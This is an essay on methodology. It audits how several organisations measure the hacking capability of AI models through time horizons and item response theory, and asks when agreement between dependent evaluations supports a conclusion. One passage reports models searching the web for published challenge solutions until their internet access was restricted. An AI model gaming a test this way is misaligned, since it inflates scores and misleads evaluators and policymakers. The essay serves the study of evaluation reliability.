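Item response theory (IRT) can compare models that have never attempted the same task. Suppose that model A took one test, model B took another, and model C took both, and that the tasks within each test are equally difficult. C solved 50% of A's test and 20% of B's, so its odds of success were 1 to 1 on A's test and 1 to 4 on B's. The odds of success are therefore a quarter as high on B's test. If A solved 80% of its own test, its odds were 4 to 1, which would be 1 to 1, or 50%, on B's test. If B solved 50% of that test, A and B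 are equally capable.

This comparison depends entirely on C. Suppose C had seen some of the answers to A's test in training and would otherwise have solved only 20% of it. Then the two tests are equally hard, and A is well ahead of B. C's contamination has distorted the comparison between A and B, even though neither of them had seen any answers.

CAISI publishes IRT estimates for overall capability and for hacking alone. The hacking scale combines ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, a set of CTF challenges, with older results from Cybench and CVE-Bench. It puts GLM-5.2 at about the level of Opus 4.6, which matches AISI's finding on its self-contained tasks. Other teams wrote most of the tasks CAISI pools, but CAISI runs the tests itself. Running them itself makes the scores easier to compare, though a weakness in CAISI's agent could affect all of them.

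The overall scale gives equal weight to five fields, including mathematics and natural sciences. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4-Pro put that model at 800 points and Opus 4.6 at 999. On a task that DeepSeek V4-Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time.

The choice of benchmarks can considerably change the estimate of how far a model lags behind closed models. DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro level with closed models about two months old. CAISI found a lag of about eight months using its own benchmarks, some of them private. It had committed to those benchmarks in advance, so it could not have chosen them to produce that result. AISI's figure of five months on self-contained hacking tasks doesn't contradict CAISI's, because CAISI's scale covers much more than hacking.

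The simple version of IRT also assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. If so, the ratio between two models' odds of success should be the same on every task. CAISI's own scores fit this badly. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 1.1 times as high. On CTF-Archive, they scored 70.5% and 48.4%, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 2.5 times as high. The comparison is approximate because these scores are averages over tasks of varying difficulty, but a scale with one number per model can only represent a compromise between these two quite different gaps.

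In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, CAISI and AISI placed the model on the hacking scale using ExploitBench alone, and warned that its interval was wider than the others as a result. The wider interval accounts for the smaller number of tasks, but not for the possibility that Kimi K3 is better or worse at building exploits than at other kinds of hacking.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a broader scale of the same kind. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* says it combines around 40 whole benchmarks using a statistical model similar to IRT. Such a scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues against putting humans and AI models on a single axis, since some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. It notes that Epoch's own analysis found signs of more than one dimension among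 the models alone, and it tests a version with four abilities. Adding abilities can improve the fit to the scores, but it requires estimating more numbers from the same data.

Estimation is a concern even in models with a single ability. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) note that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which researchers developed the standard methods. An exam may have thousands of candidates, while CAISI fitted its overall scale to 35 models. Many of those models come from the same few developers, so they may have similar strengths and weaknesses.

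IRT has its own independence assumption, *local independence*, which means that once a model's capability and the difficulty of the tasks are fixed, success on one task does not change the probability of success on another. ExploitBench probably violates this, because several of its bugs belong to the same family. In an extreme case, if a benchmark contained every task twice, the calculation would count the copies as new evidence and give an interval about 30% narrower, even though the copies add no information about the models.

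## What the projects have in common

Overlap between projects is harder to spot than duplicated tasks within one benchmark, where anyone can read the task list. Two organisations can publish under different names, in different years, and still depend on the same 40 puzzles or on one person's guess of how long a puzzle takes. An audit looks for such overlaps by splitting each project into layers, from its tasks to its funders, and comparing the projects one layer at a time. A question mark in the table means that public documents did not settle the point.

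| Layer | METR | AISI | Lyptus Research | Peters | CAISI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 228 in software, machine learning and hacking | CTFs, commissioned or adapted from public ones; ranges | Seven existing benchmarks, including Cybench | Cybench, three other public sets, one of his own | Cybench, CVE-Bench, ExploitBench, CTF-Archive | Its own, private |
| Human times | Timed for most tasks, but for only 5 of the 31 longest | Timed for over a third | Calibrated with ten professionals | First solve times; estimates made with AI help | Not used in its scale | Not used |
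| Statistical model | S-shaped curve against human time | Same | Same | Same | S-shaped curve, with difficulty inferred from results | Success rates by difficulty |
| Models tested | Leading models since 2019 | Leading models; trend starts in late 2024 | Leading models since 2019 | Leading models since 2019 | Leading American and Chinese models | Leading models, some Chinese |
| Toolkit and limit on effort | Inspect since 2026; token and time limits | Toolkit ?; 2.5 million tokens for trends | Toolkit ?; 2 million tokens | Inspect; 15 or 25 tool uses | Inspect; 100 messages in 2024, later limit ? | Toolkit ?; 1,000 turns in a study with AISI |
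| Test conditions | Self-contained tasks | No active defenders; safeguards off | Self-contained tasks; safeguards ? | Self-contained tasks; safeguards ? | Self-contained tasks; outer filters off | Puzzles, scenarios and real systems; safeguards ? |
| Access | Public models, some before release | Some models before release | Pays for public models | Paid for public models himself | Agreements with developers | Partner of developers |
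| People and contractors | A staff member funded Lyptus's work | SpecterOps, RAND; joint work with CAISI and Irregular | Peters founded it | Went on to found Lyptus | Joint tests with AISI | Partner of OpenAI and Anthropic |

All six projects test models from the same few developers, and four use the same curve. Their tasks vary more. Peters and Lyptus overlap in most layers, while METR and Irregular have little in common apart from the models.

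### Tasks and human times

Cybench is the most widely shared set of tasks. Peters and Lyptus both used it, the American institute ran it on o1 in 2024, CAISI's hacking scale includes results from it, and Irregular cites scores on it. When these projects agree that models improved quickly, part of the agreement comes from counting the same 40 puzzles several times. *Cybench* (2024) took the puzzles from only four competitions, including 17 from one run by the company HackTheBox.

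Evaluators keep finding faults in tasks they borrow from other projects. US AISI and UK AISI report that the US team fixed bugs in some Cybench puzzles. Peters found impossible tasks in existing benchmarks, and he also found models searching the web for published solutions until he restricted their internet access. An impossible task lowers every model's score, while a published solution raises the score of any model that looks it up. The next project to use the tasks inherits both faults unless it checks them itself.

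Projects can also take their human times from other projects. Peters used nearly all of Cybench's first solve times unchanged, and he used Cybench puzzles as reference points to estimate times for 150 puzzles from two other benchmarks. All his tasks longer than four minutes come from these three benchmarks, so the first solve times shaped his scale everywhere above that length. The first solve times are also inconsistent with each other, because the number of teams ranged from about 500 in one competition to 4,493 in another, and a larger field tends to produce a faster winner. In one of the four competitions, according to US AISI and UK AISI, the times cover only the eight teams that did best overall.

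Lyptus got human times from ten professionals, a source Peters lacked, so it depends less on first solve times. Its tasks still overlap with Peters's, and those from Cybench and CVE-Bench also overlap with CAISI's. Epoch AI's cyber index pools about fifteen existing benchmarks, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the influence of a fault in one popular benchmark.

AISI and Irregular depend less on public tasks. Ghanem recalls that AISI commissioned its first tasks before it began adapting public ones, though 15 of the 47 British tasks in the o1 test came from public sources.

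At both METR and AISI, human completion times are least reliable for the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes its current task suite, which includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of them. AISI has only a few timings for its six tasks of that length. The two organisations made their estimates separately, but experts who overestimate the time long tasks take in one study may well do the same in another.

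### Curves, models and software

METR, AISI, Lyptus and Peters all fit the same S-shaped curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* describes METR's method as item response theory with human time added as information about each task. CAISI's scale avoids errors in human times, but like the others it depends on a single number being enough to describe a model.

The long-run trends of METR, Peters and Lyptus all start with OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI no longer offers the original GPT-3, so METR and Peters both tested a substitute, davinci-002, and dated it to GPT-3's release in 2020. OpenAI advertises the two models as equivalent, but if davinci-002 is better, both trend lines start too high and make later progress look slower than it was. Trends that begin in 2024 avoid this problem.

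Testing more models does little to correct a poor choice of tasks, because models tend to succeed on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the successes of different models.

There is direct evidence of how much sharing the toolkit matters. AISI developed Inspect, which CAISI and Peters also use, and METR replaced its own system, Vivaria, with it in January 2026. METR ran five models on its older tasks in both systems. o3's horizon was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect. Two of the five models, o3 and GPT-4o, did significantly better in Vivaria, apparently because its scaffold suited them. On the newer task suite, three models had almost the same horizons in both systems. Inspect itself is therefore unlikely to explain why METR's results agree with those of other Inspect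 users.

Similar agents and tight limits are a more plausible source of shared error. In the o1 tests, both institutes used a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. Peters used the same design. The institutes spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and they warned that this could understate what o1 could do. The limits that Peters, Lyptus and AISI set all push scores down.

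Developers influence the results through the access they give. AISI often has only a short time to test a model before its release, and evaluators may get only an early version, as both institutes did with o1 and METR did with Claude Mythos Preview. A newer version of Mythos Preview did better in AISI's tests, so which version a project tests can change its conclusions even if its method stays the same.

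### People, contracts and citations

The grants for Lyptus's study came through Joel Becker of METR, who also co-wrote METR's 2025 paper on time horizons. On Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, Becker says he asked Peters to apply for one of these grants and then funded it in full. His main reason was that his colleagues were unusually excited about Peters's work, which built on theirs.

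Nothing suggests that Becker influenced the findings. But a researcher who thought human time was a poor measure of difficulty would probably have been less likely to get this funding. The method's use in three related studies is therefore weak evidence that experts who examine it independently accept it.

Irregular, by contrast, is linked to the companies whose models it tests. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* names OpenAI and Anthropic as partners that use its tests and research to assess their models. Developers publish their assessments in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. When Irregular argued in late 2025 that several independent signals showed a rise in capability, it took Cybench scores from system cards and drew on Anthropic's account of the GTG-1002 intrusion. Two of its four main signals therefore came at least partly from companies it works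 with.

The Cybench scores are also not fully comparable. Some cover only a subset of the 40 puzzles, and some older models' scores were adjusted downwards for contamination. If contamination also inflated the newer models' scores and nobody corrected for it, the real improvement is smaller than the rise from 10% to 82%.

AISI works with several of the other projects. In its study with Irregular on token budgets, each organisation ran its own private tasks with much higher limits than usual, 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Both found that newer models made better use of the higher limits. Because the tasks were separate, an oddity in one set could not have produced both results. But both teams gave the models a similar way to condense the record of their earlier work, and AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold.

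Contractors create links that are easy to miss. SpecterOps, which helped AISI build its ranges, also sells dozens of ready-made scenarios for testing AI. If another evaluator bought some of these, it would be using networks by the same designers as AISI's, even if the two organisations had no other connection. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) reports a study of how AI access affects what less skilled people can do. Its design is very different from that of the model tests, but AISI commissioned it, so it is not organisationally independent of AISI.

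### Errors of level and errors of trend

Shared errors do different kinds of damage. An error of *level* makes every horizon too long or too short by the same factor. An error of *trend* changes how fast horizons appear to grow. Let $H(t)$ be the horizon that a perfect test would give the best model at time $t$, and let $c(t)$ be the factor by which an actual test gets it wrong, so that the measured horizon is $c(t)H(t)$. If $D$ is the true doubling time, then

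$$\frac{1}{D_{\text{measured}}} = \frac{1}{D} + \frac{d}{dt}\log_2 c(t)$$

If $c$ is constant, the last term is zero and the error does not affect the doubling time. If $c$ falls over time, horizons appear to grow more slowly than they do.

Projects can therefore find similar trends but very different levels. Peters's doubling time for hacking is within two months of the one Kwa and colleagues found for software. Yet the best model Peters tested from spring 2025 had a horizon of six minutes, while METR's current figure for o3, released the same day, is 121 minutes, about 20 times as long.

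Part of this gap could be real, because METR finds that models' horizons differ between kinds of work even where the trends are similar. But AISI's results suggest that hacking is not 20 times harder for models than software work. At the 80% level, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's hacking tasks. METR first estimated the model's 50% horizon for software at 122 minutes, or roughly 20 to 30 minutes at 80% by METR's usual ratio. Peters's use of first solve times probably explains much of the gap.

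An error in the estimated level of capability leads to an error in timing when someone uses the trend to make a forecast. Suppose hacking horizons double every five months and a government wants to know when models will complete eight-hour attacks half the time. Starting from a horizon of six minutes in April 2025, the answer is late 2027. Starting from two hours in the same month, it is February 2026, 22 months earlier, even though the rate of progress is the same.

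Token caps affect both a model's measured time horizon and the trend across models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares 78 of its own hacking tasks with 211 METR tasks and finds that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a person needs. A cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which only the newest models could have solved. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon of the best current models from about two hours to about 14. It also made the horizon trend about 60% steeper for models from the past year.

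If the trend were 60% steeper, the doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to about 2.9, and horizons would double 4.1 times a year instead of 2.6. With 1.5 more doublings a year, the cap's effect would nearly triple annually. If the cap now makes horizons seven times too short, it made them about 2.4 times too short a year earlier.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also concludes that fixed budgets increasingly understate the capabilities of newer models, after testing up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. It covers the same fields as AISI's article and is probably the technical paper behind it, so the two should count as one finding. The paper recommends comparing generations of models over a wide range of budgets.

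The lack of defenders and other real-world complications seems to affect mainly the level of measured capability, rather than its rate of improvement. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. This is only partly reassuring about hacking, because even the messier tasks did not include a security team trying to stop the model.

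The table gives the likely effect of each shared assumption. Only the effects of token caps and messiness are supported by measurements, and the rest are judgements.

| Shared assumption | Measured capability is probably | Level or trend |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained tasks, no active defenders | Too high for real attacks | Mostly level |
| Safeguards off | Too high for public versions | Mostly level |
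| Short access before release | Too low | Level; also trend if newer models take longer to learn to use |
| First solve times as human times | Too low | Level; also trend if the error varies with task length |
| Estimated times for the longest tasks | Too high or too low | Mostly trend, because mainly the newest models solve these tasks |
| Public tasks with public solutions | Too high | Both; progress looks faster if newer models have seen more solutions |
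| A substitute for GPT-3 | Too high for 2020, if the substitute is better | Trend since 2019; progress looks slower |
| Fixed token budget | Too low, especially for newer models | Both; progress looks slower |

### AISI's comparison with METR

AISI compared its own figure of 4.7 months for hacking with 4.2 months for METR's software tasks. According to a footnote in its article, AISI calculated the METR figure by fitting a trend to METR's 80% horizons for leading models from o1-preview onward, leaving out Claude Mythos Preview. Including that model lowers the figure to four months. AISI's own trend starts at the same point, when reasoning models appeared in late 2024.

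The two estimates therefore have the same analysts, success level, starting point, and types of curve and trend line, and they use a similar selection of models. They differ in the tasks, the human times and the staff who ran the tests. AISI was right to match the success level and the period, since otherwise the figures would not be comparable, but any mistake in those choices affects both estimates.

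Other reasonable choices would have given different doubling times. In January 2026, METR reported that 50% horizons had doubled every 196 days (6.5 months) since 2019, every 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023 and every 89 days (2.9 months) since 2024. METR later corrected a fitting mistake and added new models, so the 2.9 months does not contradict AISI's 4.2. AISI's token cap matters just as much. With a budget of 50 million tokens, AISI's trend might have been close to 2.9 months, and the match with 4.2 would have disappeared.

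Someone could then have paired that 2.9 months with METR's 2.9 months and reported perfect agreement on much faster progress. This comparison would be worse than AISI's because it mixes success levels and periods, but it shows how easily two estimates can agree when each could have taken several values.

The match is also probably partly luck, because AISI's figure and the one it calculated for METR differ by only 11%, less than anyone should expect from two sets of tasks. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by 21%, from 165 to 131 days, even though it kept 155 of the old tasks, some in revised form. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, although the selection of models also changed a little.

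The comparison can still reveal errors that are specific to AISI's tests. If solutions to AISI's puzzles had leaked into the training data of recent models, AISI's trend would have become steeper while METR's changed little. A scoring fault that favoured newer models, or misjudgments by AISI's experts of how long the harder hacking tasks take, would have had a similar effect. Any large error of this kind should have made the two figures differ, unless another error cancelled it. METR's suite includes some hacking tasks, so the two sets of tests are not fully separate.

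The comparison might also show the effect of AISI's token cap. METR limits tokens too, but it checks whether each model had enough, and some of its results suggest that software tasks don't always benefit from very large budgets. If the cap slows AISI's trend, AISI's doubling time should be longer than METR's. It is, but only by half a month. If hacking and software skills were advancing at the same speed, and the cap were as restrictive as AISI's later work suggests, the gap should have been larger.

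The two projects' estimates would still match if something they share were wrong. Suppose both sets of experts judge short tasks correctly but estimate long ones at twice their true length. If each trend appears to cover four doublings, the true number is three, and the correct doubling times are 6.3 months for AISI and 5.6 for METR. The two estimates would still be close, but both would overstate the speed of progress by a third.

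Both projects also test the same kind of work. A program can score most of their tasks automatically, which also lets developers train models on similar tasks. If such training improves models more on these tasks than on real intrusions, both trends will overstate progress in hacking. Both trends start with the first reasoning models. If those models brought a burst of progress that will not continue, both doubling times include it, and a forecast based on either will overestimate future progress.

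## When agreement between dependent results supports a conclusion

AISI's doubling time for hacking and the one it calculated from METR's software results share much of their method, so they are not independent. Their agreement can still support the conclusion that progress is fast if such a match is more probable when progress is fast than when progress is slow and something else would have to produce the match.

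### The likelihood ratio

For a single result, this comparison is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Suppose a project reports fast progress 90% of the time when progress is fast and 20% of the time when progress is slow. A report of fast progress then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5.

Updating a belief means multiplying the earlier odds by the ratio. With a ratio of 4.5, someone who gave fast progress a 50% chance would move from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 4.5 to 1, or 82%. Someone who gave it 10% would move from 1 to 9 to 1 to 2, or 33%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

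If several results are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Three such reports would have a joint ratio of $4.5^3 \approx 91$, which would raise the sceptic's probability from 10% to 91%.

### Several results at once

Dependent results need a correction. Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, uses one that he takes from another philosopher of science, Wayne Myrvold. Let $E$ be the whole set of results $e_1, e_2, \dots$, and let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the rival hypotheses. Then

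$$\frac{P(E\mid h_1)}{P(E\mid h_2)} = \frac{S(E,h_1)}{S(E,h_2)} \times \prod_i \frac{P(e_i\mid h_1)}{P(e_i\mid h_2)}, \qquad S(E,h) = \frac{P(E\mid h)}{\prod_i P(e_i\mid h)}$$

The product on the right is what we would get by treating the results as independent. If $h$ were true, the results would occur together $S(E,h)$ times as often as they would by chance, so $S(E,h)$ equals 1 if they are independent given $h$.

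The results do not need to be fully independent, because only the ratio of the two $S$ values matters. If a shared tool makes results agree three times as often as they would by chance under both hypotheses, the factors of three cancel and the results support the conclusion as strongly as independent ones would. Sharing weakens the evidence when it increases agreement relative to chance more under the rival hypothesis than under the favoured one.

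Sometimes all the evidence comes from the dependence between results. Suppose that the best software score and the best hacking score each have a 10% chance of jumping in any month. On one hypothesis, a single general improvement drives both, so the jumps always come together. On the other, they have separate causes and occur independently. Each jump, considered separately, is equally probable on both hypotheses, so it favours neither. But the probability of both jumps in the same month is 10% on the first hypothesis and 1% on the second, which gives a ratio of 10 that comes entirely from $S$.

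### A fault in the shared method

The audit of the projects found several assumptions that could affect many results at once. An example with invented numbers shows how much one faulty assumption can weaken the evidence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the projects' shared method is unsound, in which case every project reports fast progress whether progress is fast or slow. If the method is sound, each project independently reports fast progress with probability 0.9 when progress is fast and 0.2 when it is slow, as before.

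The probability of one report of fast progress is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.93$ if progress is fast and $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.44$ if it is slow. The ratio is 2.11, less than half of what it would be if the method were certainly sound. For $n$ unanimous reports, it is

$$\frac{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.9^n}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2^n}$$

The last column of the table assumes that fast and slow progress were equally probable beforehand.

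| Unanimous reports of fast progress | Actual ratio | Ratio if treated as independent | Chance that the method is unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.11 | 2.11 | 44% |
| 2 | 2.64 | 4.47 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.65 | 9.44 | 54% |
| 10 | 1.81 | about 1,780 | 71% |

For three reports, $S$ is 1.01 if progress is fast and 3.59 if it is slow. $S$ is much higher for slow progress because three reports of fast progress would then almost always come from the fault. Dividing the first $S$ value by the second gives 0.281, and $0.281 \times 9.44 = 2.65$.

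The second report adds some evidence and the third almost none. After that, further agreement weakens the case. Even if progress is fast, ten projects with a sound method would all say so only 35% of the time, because each has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. With an unsound method, they would agree every time. Perfect agreement therefore suggests that the method is unsound, and an unsound method gives no information about progress. With 50 unanimous reports, the likelihood ratio would fall to 1.01.

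Some disagreement would be more convincing than unanimity. If an unsound method never produces a report of slow progress, then nine reports of fast progress and one of slow progress would show that the method is sound. The ratio would be $4.5^9 \times 0.1/0.8$, or about 95,000, but it depends heavily on that assumption. If an unsound method let each project report slow progress 5% of the time, nine out of ten would give a ratio of only 3.9, though this is still higher than the 2.4 for ten out of ten.

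A fault in a shared method that forces projects to agree limits how strong their combined evidence can be, however many projects there are. If the fault has probability $f$, the joint likelihood ratio of unanimous reports cannot exceed $1/f$, even if the method makes no errors when the fault is absent. With $f = 0.3$, the limit is about 3.3. A ratio of 10 would require an $f$ of 0.1 or less.

A report from a different method adds much stronger evidence. Suppose one project uses the doubtful method and another uses a method that cannot have that fault, with a ratio of 4.5. If both report fast progress, the joint ratio is $2.11 \times 4.5 = 9.51$. In this example, the two reports together are more convincing than any number of unanimous reports from projects that all use the doubtful method.

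### Agreement among false models

Philosophers and scientists have argued for decades about how strongly agreement between results supports a conclusion, mostly in the context of theoretical models. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins 1966) started the modern debate, and it claimed that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." The "lies" are models of ecosystems, which all contain false simplifications. Because a result may come from these simplifications rather than from nature, Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all lead to a similar result, it probably does not depend on any one simplification.

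One of Levins's examples was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a broad range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two distinct environments and from another with a continuous range of them. In both, he assumed that populations tend towards the best possible outcome and left out genetics. He therefore added a third model with a simple genetic system, and the result still held.

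Levins did not trust all agreement. Two sets of equations both implied that species which can multiply faster have smaller populations on average. He looked for the cause of this agreement and found an unintended fault that both sets shared. In both, a high growth rate also made an overcrowded population crash faster. Adding outside predators to the simpler set could reverse the result, so he called it fragile.

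His argument assumes that each model gives the result some support on its own, that the models are false in different ways, and that models that are false in different ways are unlikely to agree unless the result is true.

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993), Orzack and Sober denied that Levins's models are false in independent ways. Levins requires the models to share a biological assumption, so a fault in that assumption would affect them all. In *Robustness Analysis* (2006), Weisberg defends a version of Levins's method but notes the critics' further complaint that agreement among models is a form of confirmation without observation. Deriving the same theorem from a second set of equations adds no observations of nature.

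When two evaluation projects agree, the agreement usually rests on new observations, because the second project runs new tests. The complaint that agreement adds no new observations does apply when analysts rework the same data. For example, AISI checked its doubling time by leaving out each AI model in turn, which produced no new observations.

Reanalysing the same data can still be worthwhile. Doboszewski and Elder (2024), in *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope*, defend it for the first image of a black hole's surroundings, published in 2019. The image came from eight radio telescopes working as one instrument, and no other instrument could repeat the observation. The collaboration processed the data with several different methods and got a consistent image. Doboszewski and Elder argue that this agreement justifies confidence in the image because it shows the conclusion does not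 depend on the uncertainties of any one method. By the same reasoning, AISI's check makes it unlikely that one unusual AI model produced the trend. The check could not have revealed a mistake in the human completion times, because AISI used the same times in every calculation.

### Climate models

In climate science, as in AI evaluation, a small number of groups build on each other's work. Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton, in *What does it mean when climate models agree* (2010), surveyed six leading climate journals and found 118 articles since 1990 that used agreement between models to justify confidence. They found hardly any attempts to check whether the models were independent. They argue that nobody should be impressed when two very similar microscopes show the same thing on the same slide, and conclude that agreement without independence does not confirm anything.

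This conclusion is too strong for the example above. The three projects shared a method with a 30% chance of being worthless, but their agreement still had a ratio of 2.65. Pirtle and colleagues are right, though, that the agreement is worth much less than it appears.

They also point out that independence is hard to measure. Two accurate models will produce similar outputs because both are right, so judging independence by how much the outputs differ, as some researchers had proposed, would count them as dependent. An evaluator who treated AISI's and METR's similar doubling times as proof of dependence would make the same mistake.

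Wendy Parker attacks the other two premises. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), she concludes that when today's models agree on an open question about future climate, scientists cannot infer that the answer is probably true, or that their confidence in it should increase significantly. All the models leave out some processes, and many simplify others in the same risky way. Dethier reads her as claiming that nobody knows whether a single model's result supports such an answer at all, which is a weaker claim than saying the result counts against the answer.

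Parker also worries that models that are each right more often than not could still be more likely to agree on a falsehood than on a truth. This can happen if the shared fault is more common when the hypothesis is false. Suppose developers train harder on test-like tasks when real hacking ability stalls, so that the chance of an unsound method is 20% if progress is fast and 40% if it is slow. With the other numbers unchanged, a single report of fast progress has a ratio of 1.77 and is evidence of fast progress, but twenty unanimous reports have a ratio of 0.74 and are evidence of slow progress.

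### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), thinks both sides are wrong to ask for independence. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water and at first thought the motion was unique to that plant's pollen, but grains from other plants moved too. To test whether some life force was responsible, he tried powdered minerals and a fragment of the Sphinx, which also moved. Later physicists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. By the early twentieth century, the best remaining explanation was that molecules in the liquid were pushing the particles.

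The pollen and mineral experiments were not independent. Both used water, and both could have misled Brown if, for instance, the way he suspended the particles had caused the motion. If he had learned that this had happened in the pollen experiment, he should have doubted the mineral experiment too. Yet the mineral experiment was excellent evidence, because it ruled out life as an explanation of the earlier results. On Schupbach's account, a new test adds support when it rules out a rival explanation of the agreement so far, whatever else it shares with the earlier tests.

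Failing to repeat a result is informative for the same reason. Early electron microscope images showed bag-shaped structures, called mesosomes, inside bacteria. They appeared only when researchers prepared the samples in certain ways, which revealed that the preparation had created them.

The common-fault example fits this account. Once two projects have reported fast progress, the main rival explanation is that their shared method is unsound. A third report using the same method multiplies the ratio by only 1.003, because an unsound method would have produced that result anyway, whereas a report using the different method multiplies it by 4.5.

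In the evaluation of hacking, Irregular's private tasks made it unlikely that contamination fully explained the rising scores, and METR's comparison of toolkits made it unlikely that Inspect explained them. Repeating Cybench at another institute, even one with no connection to the others, would not have ruled out either explanation.

Schupbach's account helps only with explanations that somebody has thought of. *A Crack in the Track of the Hubble Constant* (Gueguen 2022) raises this concern about measurements of how fast the universe expands. A method based on pulsating stars called Cepheids gave about 74 in the standard unit, while the value inferred from radiation left over from the early universe was 67.4. Three newer methods then gave 73.3, 73.3 and 73.9. Many cosmologists took this agreement as proof that the higher value was no mistake and that cosmology was in crisis. Gueguen replies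 that an argument from agreement is premature until the search for unknown errors within each method has succeeded.

Gueguen has a point about one of the three, which uses another kind of pulsating star in the same chain of distance measurements as the Cepheid method, so the two could share errors. The other two don't use that chain. By Schupbach's standard, they make an error in the chain a much less likely explanation, even if each has undiscovered errors. Gueguen's rule would be too strict if it meant ignoring them. But it is sound advice for the time-horizon studies, where most of the projects use the same steps to get from human times to a fitted curve and then to a trend.

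### When more varied evidence confirms less

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found cases in which varied evidence is worse than uniform evidence. Everyone in the debate so far assumes this cannot happen. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, which Landes (2020) explains in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, a source is either perfectly reliable or gives random answers.

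Suppose a source has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source gives a positive report 20% of the time whether or not the hypothesis is true. Two positive reports from one source have probability $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2^2 = 0.232$ if the hypothesis is true and $0.8 \times 0.2^2 = 0.032$ if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 7.25. One positive report from a source has a ratio of $0.36/0.16 = 2.25$, so one from each of two independent sources gives a combined ratio of only 5.06. The two reports from a single source are stronger evidence because an unreliable source would seldom give two positive reports, so the source's consistency is evidence that it is reliable.

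This result depends on how an unreliable source behaves. François Claveau objected that a broken instrument is usually biased in one direction and keeps giving the same wrong answer. Asking such an instrument again adds no evidence. If the source in the example is biased towards yes with the same probability, its two answers together have a ratio of 2.25, the same as one answer, while the independent sources have a higher ratio of 5.06.

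Cyber evaluations are subject to both random error and bias. When a model's score varies a lot by chance, repeating the same test shows whether the score is stable, as in Bovens and Hartmann's model. Misjudged human times and a badly chosen token budget are biases that produce the same error every time, so consistent results are no evidence against them. Most of the assumptions the projects share are of this kind.

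Claveau also found cases in his model where making two sources slightly more independent reduced the support they gave, although fully independent sources always gave more support than a single one. Landes shows that these cases disappear with a simpler measure of partial independence, and argues that Claveau's measure is inconsistent. They disagree about how to measure degrees of independence, so these cases are a weak reason to doubt the value of variety.

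Another set of exceptions does not depend on that measure. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2019), Claveau and Grenier distinguish two kinds of variety: using sources that fail for different reasons, and testing different consequences of the hypothesis. They show that adding the second without the first can reduce support for the hypothesis, even when the source is probably reliable.

Their numbers fit a scoring program that marks a model's attempts at very hard challenges. The hypothesis that the model is an expert hacker has a prior probability of 50%. An expert would solve a given challenge 33% of the time, and a non-expert 1% of the time. The program has a 75% chance of working properly. A broken program has a 33% chance of marking every attempt as a success, and otherwise marks every attempt as a failure.

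| What the program has marked as a success | Chance that the model is an expert | Chance that the program marks everything as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 8% |
| One challenge | 79% | 39% |
| The same attempt, marked twice | 79% | 39% |
| Two different challenges | 67% | 67% |

A second reported success, marked by the same program, lowers the probability that the model is an expert from 79% to 67%. An expert would solve both challenges only 11% of the time, whereas a broken program that marks everything as a success would always report two, so the second success is mainly evidence that the program is broken. If a separate, equally reliable program had marked the second challenge, the probability would have risen to 93%.

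Claveau and Grenier find that testing the same consequence again beats testing a new one in 28% of the possible combinations of parameter values when the source is shared, and in 18% when the sources are independent. These percentages measure shares of a mathematical space, not how often the problem occurs in practice. Claveau and Grenier regard the preference for varied evidence as a rule of thumb with exceptions. The exception matters most to evaluators when a model suddenly solves several tasks that even a very strong model would usually fail. Evaluators should then check the scoring before adding more such tasks.

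### Dethier's reply

Dethier accepts that climate models share faults, but argues that their agreement can still be evidence. According to him, agreement supports a hypothesis over its rival if two conditions hold. Each result must be at least slightly more probable if the hypothesis is true than if the rival is. Any advantage the rival has in explaining why the results occur together must also be smaller than the product of the individual likelihood ratios.

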